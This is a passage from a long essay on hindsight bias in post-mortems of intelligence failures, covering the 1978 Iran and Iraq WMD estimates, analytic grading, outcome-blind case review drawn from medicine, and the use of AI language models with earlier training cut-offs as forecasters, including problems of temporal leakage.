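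The dated documents mattered because the people interviewed were often badly wrong about when they had formed their reactions to events, even events of three or four months earlier. They remembered the reactions themselves quite well. Some of the errors were self-serving, but others were about harmless matters, such as when a colleague had travelled to the region.

Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, separated error from what nobody could have known by asking what "failure" meant. The centre had clearly failed to anticipate events, and it had overlooked scattered evidence, available in the summer of 1978, that the Shah was in trouble. Devlin and Jervis found it much harder to say whether the analysts had misread the evidence in ways their readers could fairly expect them to avoid, and they gave no short verdict. They thought the analysts were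 unlikely to have recognised extreme danger much before September. The analysts recognised it in early November, so by that estimate a faultless analyst would have done so about two months earlier.

The inquiry's best finding was a flaw in the analysts' reasoning. They expected the Shah to use massive force if he was ever in real danger, so when he did not, they concluded that he was not in real danger. His restraint could also have meant that he was unwilling to use force. There were signs of this: he had wavered all year, and the United States was urging him to keep liberalising. The analysts had not connected that advice with their forecast, and they were startled when Jervis pointed out the discrepancy. The CIA did not allow them to comment on American policy, and they had stopped noticing what that policy was.

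They also expected the opposition to split, and its unity one day did not prove it would hold together the next. Only a crisis that threatened the regime could refute either belief. Devlin and Jervis argued that the centre should have warned its readers of this. That criticism would have been sound even if the Shah had survived, so it depends little on hindsight.

Analysts could not have learned some of the important facts from the cables they had, however carefully they read them. The Shah had cancer, and his French doctors seem not to have told even their own government. Jervis later suspected that the illness helped to explain the Shah's restraint. A bloody crackdown would have made the army more powerful, and the Shah's inexperienced son would soon have had to rule at its mercy.

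Devlin and Jervis were as careful with credit as with blame. The State Department's country director for Iran had been more accurate than the CIA, and some journalists and academics had thought the Shah weak. Devlin and Jervis did not conclude that these people were better analysts. Most of them had held a low opinion of the Shah for years, and Devlin and Jervis suspected that these people had wrongly expected him to fall several times before.

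### What the agency replied

Bowie thought hindsight had affected the inquiry despite its authors' precautions. In a memo that Jervis reprints, he objected that much of the discussion treated the revolution as bound to happen. Klaus Knorr, a Princeton professor on the CIA's Senior Review Panel, admired the work but found it a bit too harsh for the same reason.

The two men also disagreed about the CIA's older estimates. In the early 1960s the agency had warned that rapid development under an autocrat would probably end in violent upheaval, though not soon. Knorr called these estimates very good in retrospect, while Bowie said the agency had "cried wolf" for nearly twenty years and taught later analysts to wait for strong evidence. Both readings fit the record, because a forecast of upheaval with no date can't be proved wrong until the regime has ended peacefully.

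William Leonhart, a former ambassador on the same panel, pointed out that the inquiry kept calling for "more thorough weighing" of evidence and more probing analysis but never stated what conclusion these would have produced. He also asked for proof that managers had failed to review the analysts' work. Jervis concedes that he had little. His evidence was that the written records he mainly worked from contained few comments by managers, and that nobody he interviewed mentioned a manager asking a probing question.

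David Blee, who had overseen estimates on the region until July 1978, disputed the authors' claim that the centre began a new estimate on Iran simply because the last one was old. He said he had asked for the new estimate himself, partly because leftist and religious groups in the underground opposition were starting to work together. He had called it "Iran: How Reliable an Ally?", and remembered that the Defense Intelligence Agency's representatives had orders to oppose the title because it cast doubt on military aid.

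His memory also bears on whether policy influenced the analysis. Devlin and Jervis had found no evidence that it did, using a sensible test. If loyalty to policy had made analysts optimistic, the State Department's intelligence bureau, which was closer to policy, should have been more optimistic than the CIA, and reporters should have been much more pessimistic. Neither was true. This is evidence against a strong and general influence, but it doesn't rule out the kind of pressure Blee described, which may determine whether anyone asks an awkward question at all.

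Jervis heard nothing from the CIA about the inquiry, "not even a pro forma thank you". Stansfield Turner, the director, reportedly considered it a harsh indictment, and at first only top officials could read it. The agency later used it in training courses. Friends told Jervis that it had a noticeable effect there, but he had no way to measure this.

### Whether a better warning would have changed policy

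President Carter complained in November 1978 about the quality of political intelligence, and newspapers soon reported that the White House had been acting without adequate information. Jervis observes that politicians are happy for the public to blame intelligence agencies, because this shifts responsibility away from them. The complaint assumes that a better-informed White House would have acted differently and that this would have affected the outcome.

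Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, doubts the first half of that assumption. By September 1978 the intelligence had improved and some of it was dire, yet the administration never reassessed its support for the Shah. Senior officials paid little attention to intelligence on Iran until early autumn, and in September they were busy with the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. An earlier warning would have gone to the same people when they had even less reason to read it.

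It is also unclear what they could have done. Balzer sets out two alternative histories. In one, Washington presses the Shah to share power with the moderate opposition while it still has influence, and the monarchy survives with reduced powers. In the other, the moderates are too weak after years of repression and exile, and Khomeini's movement overpowers them anyway. Jervis thinks that by November the Shah could no longer have brokered a compromise and that a military coup would probably have failed. He also doubts there were good options earlier.

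Each link in this chain reduces the value of better analysis. Suppose better methods had a 50 per cent chance of producing a clear alarm in September, the alarm had a 30 per cent chance of changing policy, and the new policy had a 20 per cent chance of saving a friendly government. Better methods would then have had a 3 per cent chance of saving it. These figures are invented, and with stakes this large, even a 3 per cent chance could make better methods worthwhile. But they show how someone can accept every criticism of the analysts and still think the analysts had little to do with the loss of Iran. An early warning might have been more useful for preparing for the Shah's fall, for example by planning how to replace the listening posts in Iran that tracked Soviet missile tests.

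### Iraq's weapons and the recorded dissent

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, and inspectors then found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). INR thought that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but found the evidence inadequate to show that he had restarted a comprehensive effort to get them. Most agencies believed that Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. INR agreed with the Energy Department's specialists that the tubes were poorly suited to that use, and INR thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. It also called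 reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

INR deserves credit for this, because it reached a better conclusion from largely the same evidence and wrote down its reasons before the war. But it did not dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. INR had also been more pessimistic than the CIA about the Shah, although Jervis found that it had no expert on Iranian politics. People remember both cases because the majority was wrong, so the two cases can't show whether INR's dissents are usually worth heeding. Someone would also have to examine the dissents in which the majority turned out to be right.

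Jervis also studied the Iraq case for the government. He thinks the analysts made real, correctable errors, but that correcting them would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. Iraq had once hidden an advanced weapons programme and was still hostile to the West. At several points the mistaken conclusions explained the information better than the true ones did. He accuses the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry of almost always judging whether an inference was reasonable by whether it proved correct.

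Jervis also shows how easily a counterfactual can seem proven. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent several days questioning intelligence officials about the evidence before he presented the case for war to the United Nations in February 2003. His speech was still badly wrong. Jervis is sure that if Powell had skipped those sessions, critics would have claimed that the questioning would have exposed many of the mistakes.

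He also does not think a more careful estimate would have stopped the war. This is plausible. If leaders are willing to invade whenever the chance of hidden weapons is above 30 per cent, lowering the estimate from 95 to 70 per cent would not change their decision. Jervis (2017) points out in *The mother of all post-mortems* that the attacks of September 2001 had made both governments less tolerant of unlikely but terrible events. Their thresholds may therefore have been low.

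The document's history also suggests that it had little influence. According to an account quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, Democrats in Congress requested the estimate, and the administration's public campaign for war began before it was written. Staff who kept the copies said that only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before voting, which would mean that most members never saw the dissent in it and could not have been persuaded by it.

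Jervis's account faces two good objections. INR did reach a different conclusion about the nuclear programme, so at least on that question, better analysis could have done more than reduce confidence. The nuclear claim was also the most frightening part of the case for war.

The other objection concerns what happened after October 2002. Inspectors returned to Iraq and, with Saddam's eventual cooperation, found no weapons programmes. Jervis himself is puzzled that neither the American nor the British agencies re-evaluated their estimates in the last month before the war. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they said, and had essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work. This fits badly with his view that political pressure does not explain the failure. Analysts who give up because the decision has been made are responding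 to politics, even if nobody pressures them. His defence of the estimate is much stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003, because by then the agencies had failed to revise their judgement in light of the new evidence.

### What failures alone can't show

In *Why postmortems fail* (2022), Jervis generalized these complaints, arguing that inquiries study only failures, lack comparison cases, and do not test their explanations.

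Suppose, for example, that an agency produces 200 estimates and 10 of them fail. An inquiry finds that 9 of the 10 rested on an assumption nobody had examined, and blames the assumption. The inquiry did not read the 190 sound estimates, and the table shows two possible histories for them.

| Sound estimates that also rested on an unexamined assumption | Failure rate with such an assumption | Failure rate without one |
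|---|---|---|
| 171 of 190 | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 38 of 190 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 1 of 153 (0.7%) |

Unexamined assumptions make no difference in the top row, so a costly programme to remove them would achieve nothing, but in the bottom row they are probably the most important thing to fix. The inquiry cannot tell the two cases apart from its own files, which are identical in both.

Popular explanations of intelligence failure often cite habits that may be just as common in successes. In Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*, Wirtz describes how people dismiss information that does not fit what they already believe. The analysts who misjudged the Shah did this, but so, probably, did analysts who correctly ignored a false rumour that some other ruler was about to fall. The habit can explain failure only if it is stronger or more common in failures than in successes.

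Devlin and Jervis admitted that their own inquiry had this weakness. They could not tell, for example, whether the CIA generally overestimated the staying power of right-wing regimes without comparing its record on left-wing ones. They asked for studies of successes and of false alarms, in which analysts had expected a government to fall and it survived. Investigators who examine only surprises will keep telling analysts to raise more alarms, even if the agency already raises too many. A better design would match each failure with similar cases that ended well.

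Studying a single failure is still useful. Jervis argues that it can show how people went astray and allow comparisons within the case, as when he compared the CIA's optimism with that of reporters and other governments. A close reading can also find faults that are faults whatever the outcome, such as a belief that nothing could refute. But an inquiry needs the missing cases to establish how much a fault contributed to the failure, or how much a reform would help.

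Several inquiries into the same failure can still leave it unexplained. Four official investigations followed the attack on Pearl Harbor, and according to Jervis they could neither explain what had happened nor settle the political argument. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also led to four post-mortems of the CIA, two of them internal. In *The Politics of Postmortems*, Holland uses these four to examine whether personal, political and institutional pressures distort such findings.

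The Chilcot report, the product of Britain's exceptionally thorough inquiry into the Iraq war, insists at several points that it does not use hindsight. Jervis praises its detail but argues that the whole inquiry rested on hindsight, since it took place only because the war was widely seen as an unnecessary failure. He writes that "successes appear self-validating" and rarely receive critical scrutiny. If Saddam had possessed the weapons, few people would have cared that the agencies had overstated their certainty or trusted poor sources.

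### Whether accident investigators do better

Defenders of post-mortems can point to transport accident investigations. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* quotes a 2005 RAND report that describes the US National Transportation Safety Board as having a reputation as the world's most important independent safety investigator. A reputation is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents, but there are good reasons to expect these investigations to be more reliable than intelligence post-mortems.

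Above all, air accident investigators can sometimes test whether a different decision would have worked. In 2009 an airliner lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. To find out whether he could have reached a runway, investigators studied attempts by pilots in a simulator. About half of those who turned back at once landed safely. When a pilot first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide, the attempt failed. The delay removed an advantage of hindsight, since the simulator pilots knew from the start what was wrong. People reviewing the intelligence on the Shah's fall cannot rerun events in this way.

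Aviation investigators also have wreckage, flight recorders and many uneventful flights by the same types of aircraft. If a part has failed, they can find out how often it fails elsewhere. People investigating an AI developer's release are somewhere in between. They may be able to re-run the model with a different safeguard, but not the meeting at which managers overruled the reviewer.

Without such tests, accident inquiries have much the same problem as intelligence ones. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* coded 966 findings from investigations of accidents and failed engineering projects. Inadequate testing was a finding in both the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster and the troubled F-35 fighter programme. Comparing many failures improves on reading one report at a time because it shows which findings recur, but it doesn't show how many successful projects also had inadequate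 testing.

Medicine's experience is a warning against copying only the form of an accident inquiry. Hospitals widely use root cause analysis, which traces an incident back to its underlying causes. A review of investigations in community mental health, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations in adult community*, found that over 80 per cent of the literature treated it as the dominant approach. The review mainly criticises the method for oversimplifying causation, and cites work arguing that it is poorly suited to rare and complex events such as suicide. Health leaders interviewed for *Investigating the investigations* complained that inquiries looked at incidents one by one, failed to prevent similar ones, and led to recommendations whose effects nobody properly monitored. Their complaints match the faults that Jervis's argument predicts, though they don't prove that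 the inquiries failed.

So the argument goes too far if it means that every post-mortem must fail. An inquiry can make up for a narrow choice of cases if it can run experiments or draw on a large record of normal operation, but inquiries into serious failures of political judgement can rarely do either.

### Grading the reasoning

American intelligence agencies now also evaluate reports without waiting for a failure. After the inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq war, Congress required regular reviews of analytic quality. A directive known as ICD 203 sets out the standards, which include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives and arguing logically.

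Riehle describes how a group in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence grades a random sample of reports each year. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. They then discuss their scores and agree on a grade, which a third grader reviews. Making accurate judgements is one of the nine standards, but the group does not grade it because accuracy is so difficult to determine.

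This design avoids two of the main faults of post-mortems. Random sampling includes successes, failures and reports whose subject never became news. Graders who ignore the outcome can also criticise bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Many of the CIA's articles on Iran in 1978 gave one interpretation and little supporting evidence, and they would have deserved low marks for how poorly they considered alternatives even if the Shah had stayed in power.

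The Defense Intelligence Agency runs a similar scheme, in which the graders come from a different division than the report's authors. It publishes the scores only in aggregate, to guide training, so analysts have less reason to fear them. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then the agency's deputy director for analysis, said the reviews showed steady improvement. The analysis may have got better, or analysts may have learned what graders look for.

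Riehle cites research by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, who found that evaluations under ICD 203 can vary widely between graders and that graders need training to calibrate their scores. The agencies offer training, but Riehle doubts that it can fully overcome differences in graders' backgrounds. When he oversaw military counterintelligence analysis, he revived a grading programme that ended soon after he left.

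Simple agreement rates can also make graders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two graders each score 70 per cent of reports as 2, 20 per cent as 3 and the rest as 1. They would agree on 54 per cent of reports even if they assigned those scores at random. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, they are doing only slightly better than chance. An organisation that copies this system should keep the scores that graders gave before they talked, because the agreed grade doesn't show how much they first disagreed.

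Tim van Gelder, another critic whom Riehle cites, warns that a tired or bored grader may resort to "box-ticking", looking for superficial signs that a report follows the standards and missing its deeper quality. The Iraq estimate, for example, recorded a serious dissent, which a hurried grader might accept as proof that the agencies had considered alternatives. It would be much better to ask whether the majority had answered INR's argument about the tubes, but that question takes far longer to settle. Josh Kerbel worries that writing to a list of standards discourages the creativity that complex problems require.

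The main doubt is whether highly graded reports contain better judgements. Thorburn and colleagues, also cited by Riehle, deny that ratings under ICD 203 are a valid measure of analytic rigour. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior intelligence official, thinks the standards help analysts avoid pitfalls but will not necessarily make them accurate. The agencies could check whether forecasts in highly graded reports come true more often than those in poorly graded ones. The forecasts would have to be precise enough to check, and the reports would have to be graded before the outcome was known.

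## Reviewing old cases without knowing how they ended

Most organisations didn't grade their safety advice before the results came in, but they can still run an outcome-blind review. Assessors judge a past case on the information available at the time, without knowing how it ended.

The Israeli army reportedly uses a version of this in training. Michal Gordon describes it in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (2014), based on accounts from colleagues who had served in the Intelligence Corps. Cadets receive the intelligence analysts had before the Yom Kippur War, altered just enough to disguise its origin, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Year after year, they fail to predict it. This account is second-hand and has no figures, but it suggests that the war was harder to foresee than Israelis later believed. The exercise would be more informative if cadets also read disguised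 files from crises that ended peacefully. If they put the risk of attack at 30 per cent in the war file and 5 per cent in the others, the evidence did point towards war, even though the cadets thought an attack unlikely.

### Assembling the files

The organiser first sets a cut-off date, usually just before the managers made their decision, and collects only documents that existed by then. This excludes the incident report and later emails reinterpreting events. The rule for choosing the date should be the same for every case. If a worrying test result arrived the morning after a release meeting, setting the cut-off one day later would make a reasonable decision look reckless.

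Old documents may have been edited since, and the edits can add information that nobody had at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which drastically changed its reported 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data repositories no longer report the original figures. A developer's shared documents can change in the same way, so the organiser needs the version that managers could have read on the day. Assessors may still know less than the managers did, because archives don't include what people only said aloud.

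The organiser then removes later annotations, such as highlighting, comments and the verdicts of earlier assessors, because they may sway the new assessors. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports evidence of this from English breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram. When the first reader recalled a woman for further tests, the second did the same 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they could not. Differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap. The safety reviewer's original advice is harder to deal with, because the managers had it when they made their decision. One group of assessors can read the file with the advice and another without it.

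Whoever compiles the file usually knows how the case ended, and may pick out the documents that seem to lead to that outcome. This could happen even in a careful design, such as that of the Norwegian study *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*. Two obstetricians from other hospitals judged the care in each delivery without knowing which babies had died. They worked from summaries by the study's first author, who left out the newborn's condition. An author who knows that a baby died may still dwell on the warning signs without meaning to. The obstetricians also received copies of the fetal heart recordings, which are harder to slant. A safety organiser can reduce the problem by including every document in the release folder, or by asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to choose the documents.

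### Mixing in cases that ended well

Assessors who know that reviews follow failures can guess that a case ended badly, even if the file contains no trace of the outcome. Michal Gordon proposes a remedy modelled on the police line-up. An expert witness would receive several detailed cases, all but one of them known to be free of negligence, and say whether any of the decisions was negligent. For a safety review, the organiser would mix each failed release with similar releases that ended well.

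The organiser should match cases on features known before the decision, such as the type of product and the number of users. The review can then no longer test whether those features predict incidents. For example, if the organiser pairs every incident that drew an objection with an uneventful release that also drew one, the review can compare the content of the two objections, but it can't test whether objections predict incidents.

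Mixing also distorts the base rate, which is how often an event happens across all comparable cases. In the earlier example, 5 of the developer's 188 releases caused serious incidents, a rate of 2.7 per cent. If an organiser mixes those 5 files with 20 from uneventful releases, assessors who guess the mixture will start from a risk of 20 per cent. If the 20 files are a random sample of the 183 uneventful releases, the organiser can correct an assessor's estimate by multiplying its odds by 20/183, which turns a stated probability of 50 per cent into about 10 per cent. The correction is only approximate if the 20 files were chosen to match the 5 closely.

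The organiser can hide the decision as well as the outcome. Legal scholars have suggested this for trials in which either choice carried a risk, though Michal Gordon doubts that real choices are often so clear-cut. Hiding the decision suits release decisions better than most, because a file that stops before the meeting doesn't reveal what was chosen. The organiser can also include releases that the developer held back, though nobody will know how they would have turned out.

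### Questions first, results afterwards

Assessors should write down both a probability of serious harm and a recommended decision, because hindsight can distort the first without changing the second. In one experiment that Michal Gordon describes, judges ruled on the legality of a police search in much the same way whether or not they knew what it had found. But those who knew overestimated how likely the search had been to find evidence, and a review that recorded only the rulings would have missed this bias.

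Assessors should also say whether they recognise the case. An organiser can't hide how a famous disaster ended, but can sometimes disguise which case it is. In *A Challenging Case of Data Analysis*, Franklin gives students data from the inquiry into the Challenger space shuttle, presented as a fictitious decision with low stakes. This can hide the outcome, but it also changes the decision students face, because people may accept a risk in a trivial matter that they would refuse to impose on astronauts. The students' reading of the data is therefore better evidence about the real case than the decision they recommend.

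The organiser reveals the results only after collecting these answers. Radiologists in the Norwegian screening trial described in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* followed a strict version of this rule. Five of them first read scans blind, then turned to 110 apparently clear scans of women who had later received a cancer diagnosis. In 53 of these, none of the five had seen anything suspicious, so they classed the scans as true negatives and did not look at them again. They discussed the other 57 while looking at the later images and test results. Hindsight could influence their verdicts on those 57, but it could not lead them to count any of the 53 as missed cancers.

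### How much blinding changes the verdict

The best numbers come from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Reviewers re-read the old scans to see whether someone missed the cancer. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) reports a study in which six radiologists reviewed 231 of these cases in several ways. In the blind reviews, the organisers mixed the interval cancers with 117 cancers found by screening and 373 normal cases.

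| Type of review | Interval cancers judged to have been missed |
|---|---|
| Blind, one reader | 19.9% |
| Blind, readers in pairs | 23.4% |
| Informed, one reader | 35.9% |
| Informed, consensus of readers | 33.8% |

Individual readers who had the later information found 83 missed cancers, and blinded readers found 46. An inquiry using the informed method would have blamed the original radiologists for 37 more errors. Even with blinded readers, the result depended on how suspicious a scan had to look before it counted as missed, and under the strictest standard only 1.3 per cent did. So a safety review needs to set its standard before anyone opens a file.

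Knowing that a review is under way may also bias the readers. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, slipped 21 old films into radiologists' daily work under false identifiers. The radiologists found 3 missed cancers, while earlier readers who knew they were doing a special review had found 6 in the same films. With so few films, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the method is worth copying. A developer could slip an old release file into a reviewer's normal workload.

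Including cases that ended well shows how often an alarm is raised when nothing is wrong. In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists to read interval cancers mixed with 90 normal scans. The radiologists judged that 37 of 119 cancers might have been missed. An AI system gave 25.2 per cent of the cancers a score of at least 50 out of 100, which on its own suggests that it could have caught a quarter of them. But 13.4 per cent of women without breast cancer also score that high, so an alarm at that level is only about twice as common before an interval cancer as it is in healthy women.

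Blind readings can also test what expert witnesses tell a court. For *Objective Determination of Standard of Care* (2010), Semelka, Ryan and colleagues took a CT scan from a settled lawsuit in which four experts for the plaintiff had identified three injuries that the original radiologist did not report. The researchers mixed it with five other scans and sent the set to 31 radiologists who did not know about the lawsuit. Nineteen saw one of the injuries, and nobody saw either of the other two. According to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, all 31 found the three obvious problems in one comparison scan, and 30 correctly read another from a similar accident, so carelessness does not explain the missed injuries.

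If none of 31 readers sees an injury, probably fewer than about 9 per cent of all radiologists would see it. That is strong evidence that missing it was normal practice. It does not show why the four witnesses saw it, since unlike the blind readers, they both knew about the injury and worked for the plaintiff.

Courts could instead hide from experts which side hired them. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial. When one side's expert had reviewed the case without knowing which side was asking, the odds of a verdict for that side roughly doubled. The study measured persuasiveness, not accuracy. But it gives an organisation a selfish reason to pay for blinded assessors, because outsiders are more likely to believe their favourable findings.

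### AI models that have not read the ending

Human assessors cannot forget how a famous case ended. An AI language model whose training data end before the event has no information about the outcome, and an organiser can run it on the same file many times. The model also needs a frozen evidence file, a fixed collection of documents as they stood at the cut-off date. This gives every assessor access to the same evidence, but *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that assessors can then find only what the collection's makers chose to include.

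The most useful test of this method so far is Bench to the Future 2, built at the company FutureSearch and described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,417 questions about events in late 2025 and a frozen collection of about 15 million documents. AI agents search the collection, then give a probability and their reasons. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of what had happened after the questions were asked, so the main comparisons used models with earlier cut-offs.

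Liptay and colleagues wanted to separate bad judgement from bad luck. One result isn't enough to do that, so they built a better forecaster, using techniques such as averaging several runs and correcting known biases. It had a Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, of 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus 4.6, the best single agent. They then selected 130 of Opus's forecasts: the roughly 5 per cent that scored worst overall and the 5 per cent that scored worst relative to the better forecaster. Expert human forecasters found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 and judged most to be of high quality.

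One of the 24 was about a Nigerian university staff union. Opus put the chance of a new national strike at 72 per cent, relying heavily on the union president's threat that the next stage would be total. Opus had also read his statement that the union would meet again before deciding, but left it out of its final analysis. The better forecaster said 30 per cent, citing progress in the talks and the approach of Christmas. No strike followed. Leaving out the statement was an error whether or not a strike followed, and anyone can confirm this from the record of what Opus read.

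The comparison reduces the influence of luck but does not remove it, because the outcome still determines which forecasts the experts examine. On the strike question, the squared error was 0.52 for Opus and 0.09 for the better forecaster. If the union had gone on strike, the errors would have been 0.08 and 0.49, and nobody would have looked for a mistake by Opus. It would be fairer to select questions by how much the forecasts disagreed and show experts both sets of reasons without the result. Like most post-mortems, the experts' review also left out the forecasts that turned out well, and Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that it neglected cases where the agent was right for the wrong reason.

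The frozen collection can also help distinguish poor research from poor judgement. Opus scored 0.131 (lower is better) when it did its own searches. When every model received the same research summaries and could not search further, Opus scored 0.153, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.141. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from finding evidence. If a reviewer missed a danger, a safety inquiry could run a similar test by giving other assessors only the documents the reviewer had read.

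### How later knowledge leaks in

The choice of question can reveal the ending to an AI model, and this is easy to overlook. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a birthday due in 2026. A model that knows its answers are being checked in 2025 can tell that the answer isn't yes. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset, and 10 per cent in another, revealed their answers because they had been settled early. A safety review makes the same mistake if it asks whether a six-month-old release will cause an incident within a year of its launch and includes only settled cases, because the only settled cases are releases that have already caused one. The wording of a question can reveal just as much, so every file should come with the same general question about serious harm.

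Searching the live web with a date limit is unreliable because pages change without getting a new date, and search engines rank old pages using current knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic.

Official training cut-offs are also imprecise. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023, but it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November when its prompt gave November as the cut-off. Paleka and colleagues could not rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off. Using a model released before the event is safer still, provided nobody has since updated its instructions.

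*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned later does not work, because models cannot reliably tell when the information they know became available. Fischhoff's students failed at a similar task.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can badly distort an assessment. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model the leak as a pull towards the truth. If H is the honest forecast, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the strength of the pull, the model's forecast is

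(1 − w)H + wY.

Pulling an estimate a fraction w of the way toward the known outcome multiplies its error by 1 − w and its squared error by (1 − w)². A pull of one half therefore removes three quarters of the squared error, which makes the model look far more skilled than it is. The distortion is greatest when the outcome was a surprise, as most serious incidents are. Suppose a release had a 4 per cent risk of causing an incident and then caused one. A pull of one half raises the estimate to 52 per cent, so managers who took a small risk seem to have accepted roughly even odds of an incident.

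To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but stated how the events had ended in only one copy's set. That copy scored better, and its scores rose further when the outcomes were repeated more often. For the most surprising outcomes, knowing the ending shifted estimates about 0.16 of the way towards what happened. This was less than the formula assumed, but it would still turn a 4 per cent risk into 19 per cent.

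Leaks are hard to detect in a finished model. The usual check compares its scores on events before and after its cut-off, but a model can legitimately have more information about the period near the cut-off. When Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events too recent for any of them to have memorised, four still appeared to have a leak. With better methods, they found a clear sign of a leak in GPT-5.5 and no significant leak in five other models at the dates they tested, though those tests could have missed small leaks.

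### From public events to confidential files

A confidential safety file has an advantage over a news story because it is probably not in the model's training data. But the incident itself may have become public, and a newer model may have been trained on later research showing that a certain kind of fault is dangerous. It would then judge the managers by knowledge that the whole field lacked at the time. An older model avoids this problem but is usually a weaker assessor, so the method works better for a case from last year than for one from five years ago.

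Skill at forecasting public events may not carry over to safety files. Bench to the Future 2 consists largely of questions about politics, policy and economics, which newspapers cover heavily. A release file, by contrast, may contain a few technical reports and no record of the conversation that mattered most. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that success on current forecasting tests produces forecasting ability that generalises. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports that, even on public questions, agents built on eight leading models on average did worse than a constant 50 per cent forecast about a quarter of the time.

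Before relying on a model, a developer can test it on the developer's own past releases. The developer could place each of its five incidents in a line-up with four matched releases and ask the model which of the five files looks most dangerous. Picking out two of the incidents would mean little, because random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Guessing would pick out at least four less than 1 per cent of the time, but the developer would still have to make sure that the model had not read about the incidents.

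## Recording predictions before the outcome is known

Anyone who studies an old case has to work out what people believed before they knew how it ended. A prediction log, a dated record of forecasts that nobody can alter afterwards, removes much of that work. The safety reviewer enters a forecast before each decision, and someone else later records what happened.

Heuer learned how rare such records are when he tried to test the memories of intelligence analysts. He writes in his chapter for the CIA that old estimates can be checked only if the analysts stated them as numbers, such as a 75 per cent chance, and it is clear whether the event happened. CIA estimates seldom met these conditions, and he found only a few analysts with suitable forecasts, on two subjects. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 379 declassified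 American estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which only 4 per cent of the key judgements used numbers.

### What gets lost in words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

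Ten years later, a vague phrase may have contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, evaluated an early version of a CIA plan to land exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the odds of success at about 30 per cent but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as encouragement. Kennedy later approved a revised plan that moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs.

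The 30 per cent figure deserves some caution, because it comes from a book published in 1979 and the conclusions in the Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum give no odds that could confirm it. The chiefs also wrote that even if the plan did not achieve everything at once, it "could contribute to the eventual overthrow of the Castro regime", a second prediction vague enough to fit almost any result.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics that volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA. They sorted the forecasts into the ranges that common expressions of probability cover, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier scores. The table gives the average increase in error.

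| Way of expressing the forecast | All forecasters | Top 2 per cent of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranges, as with "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three ranges: low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
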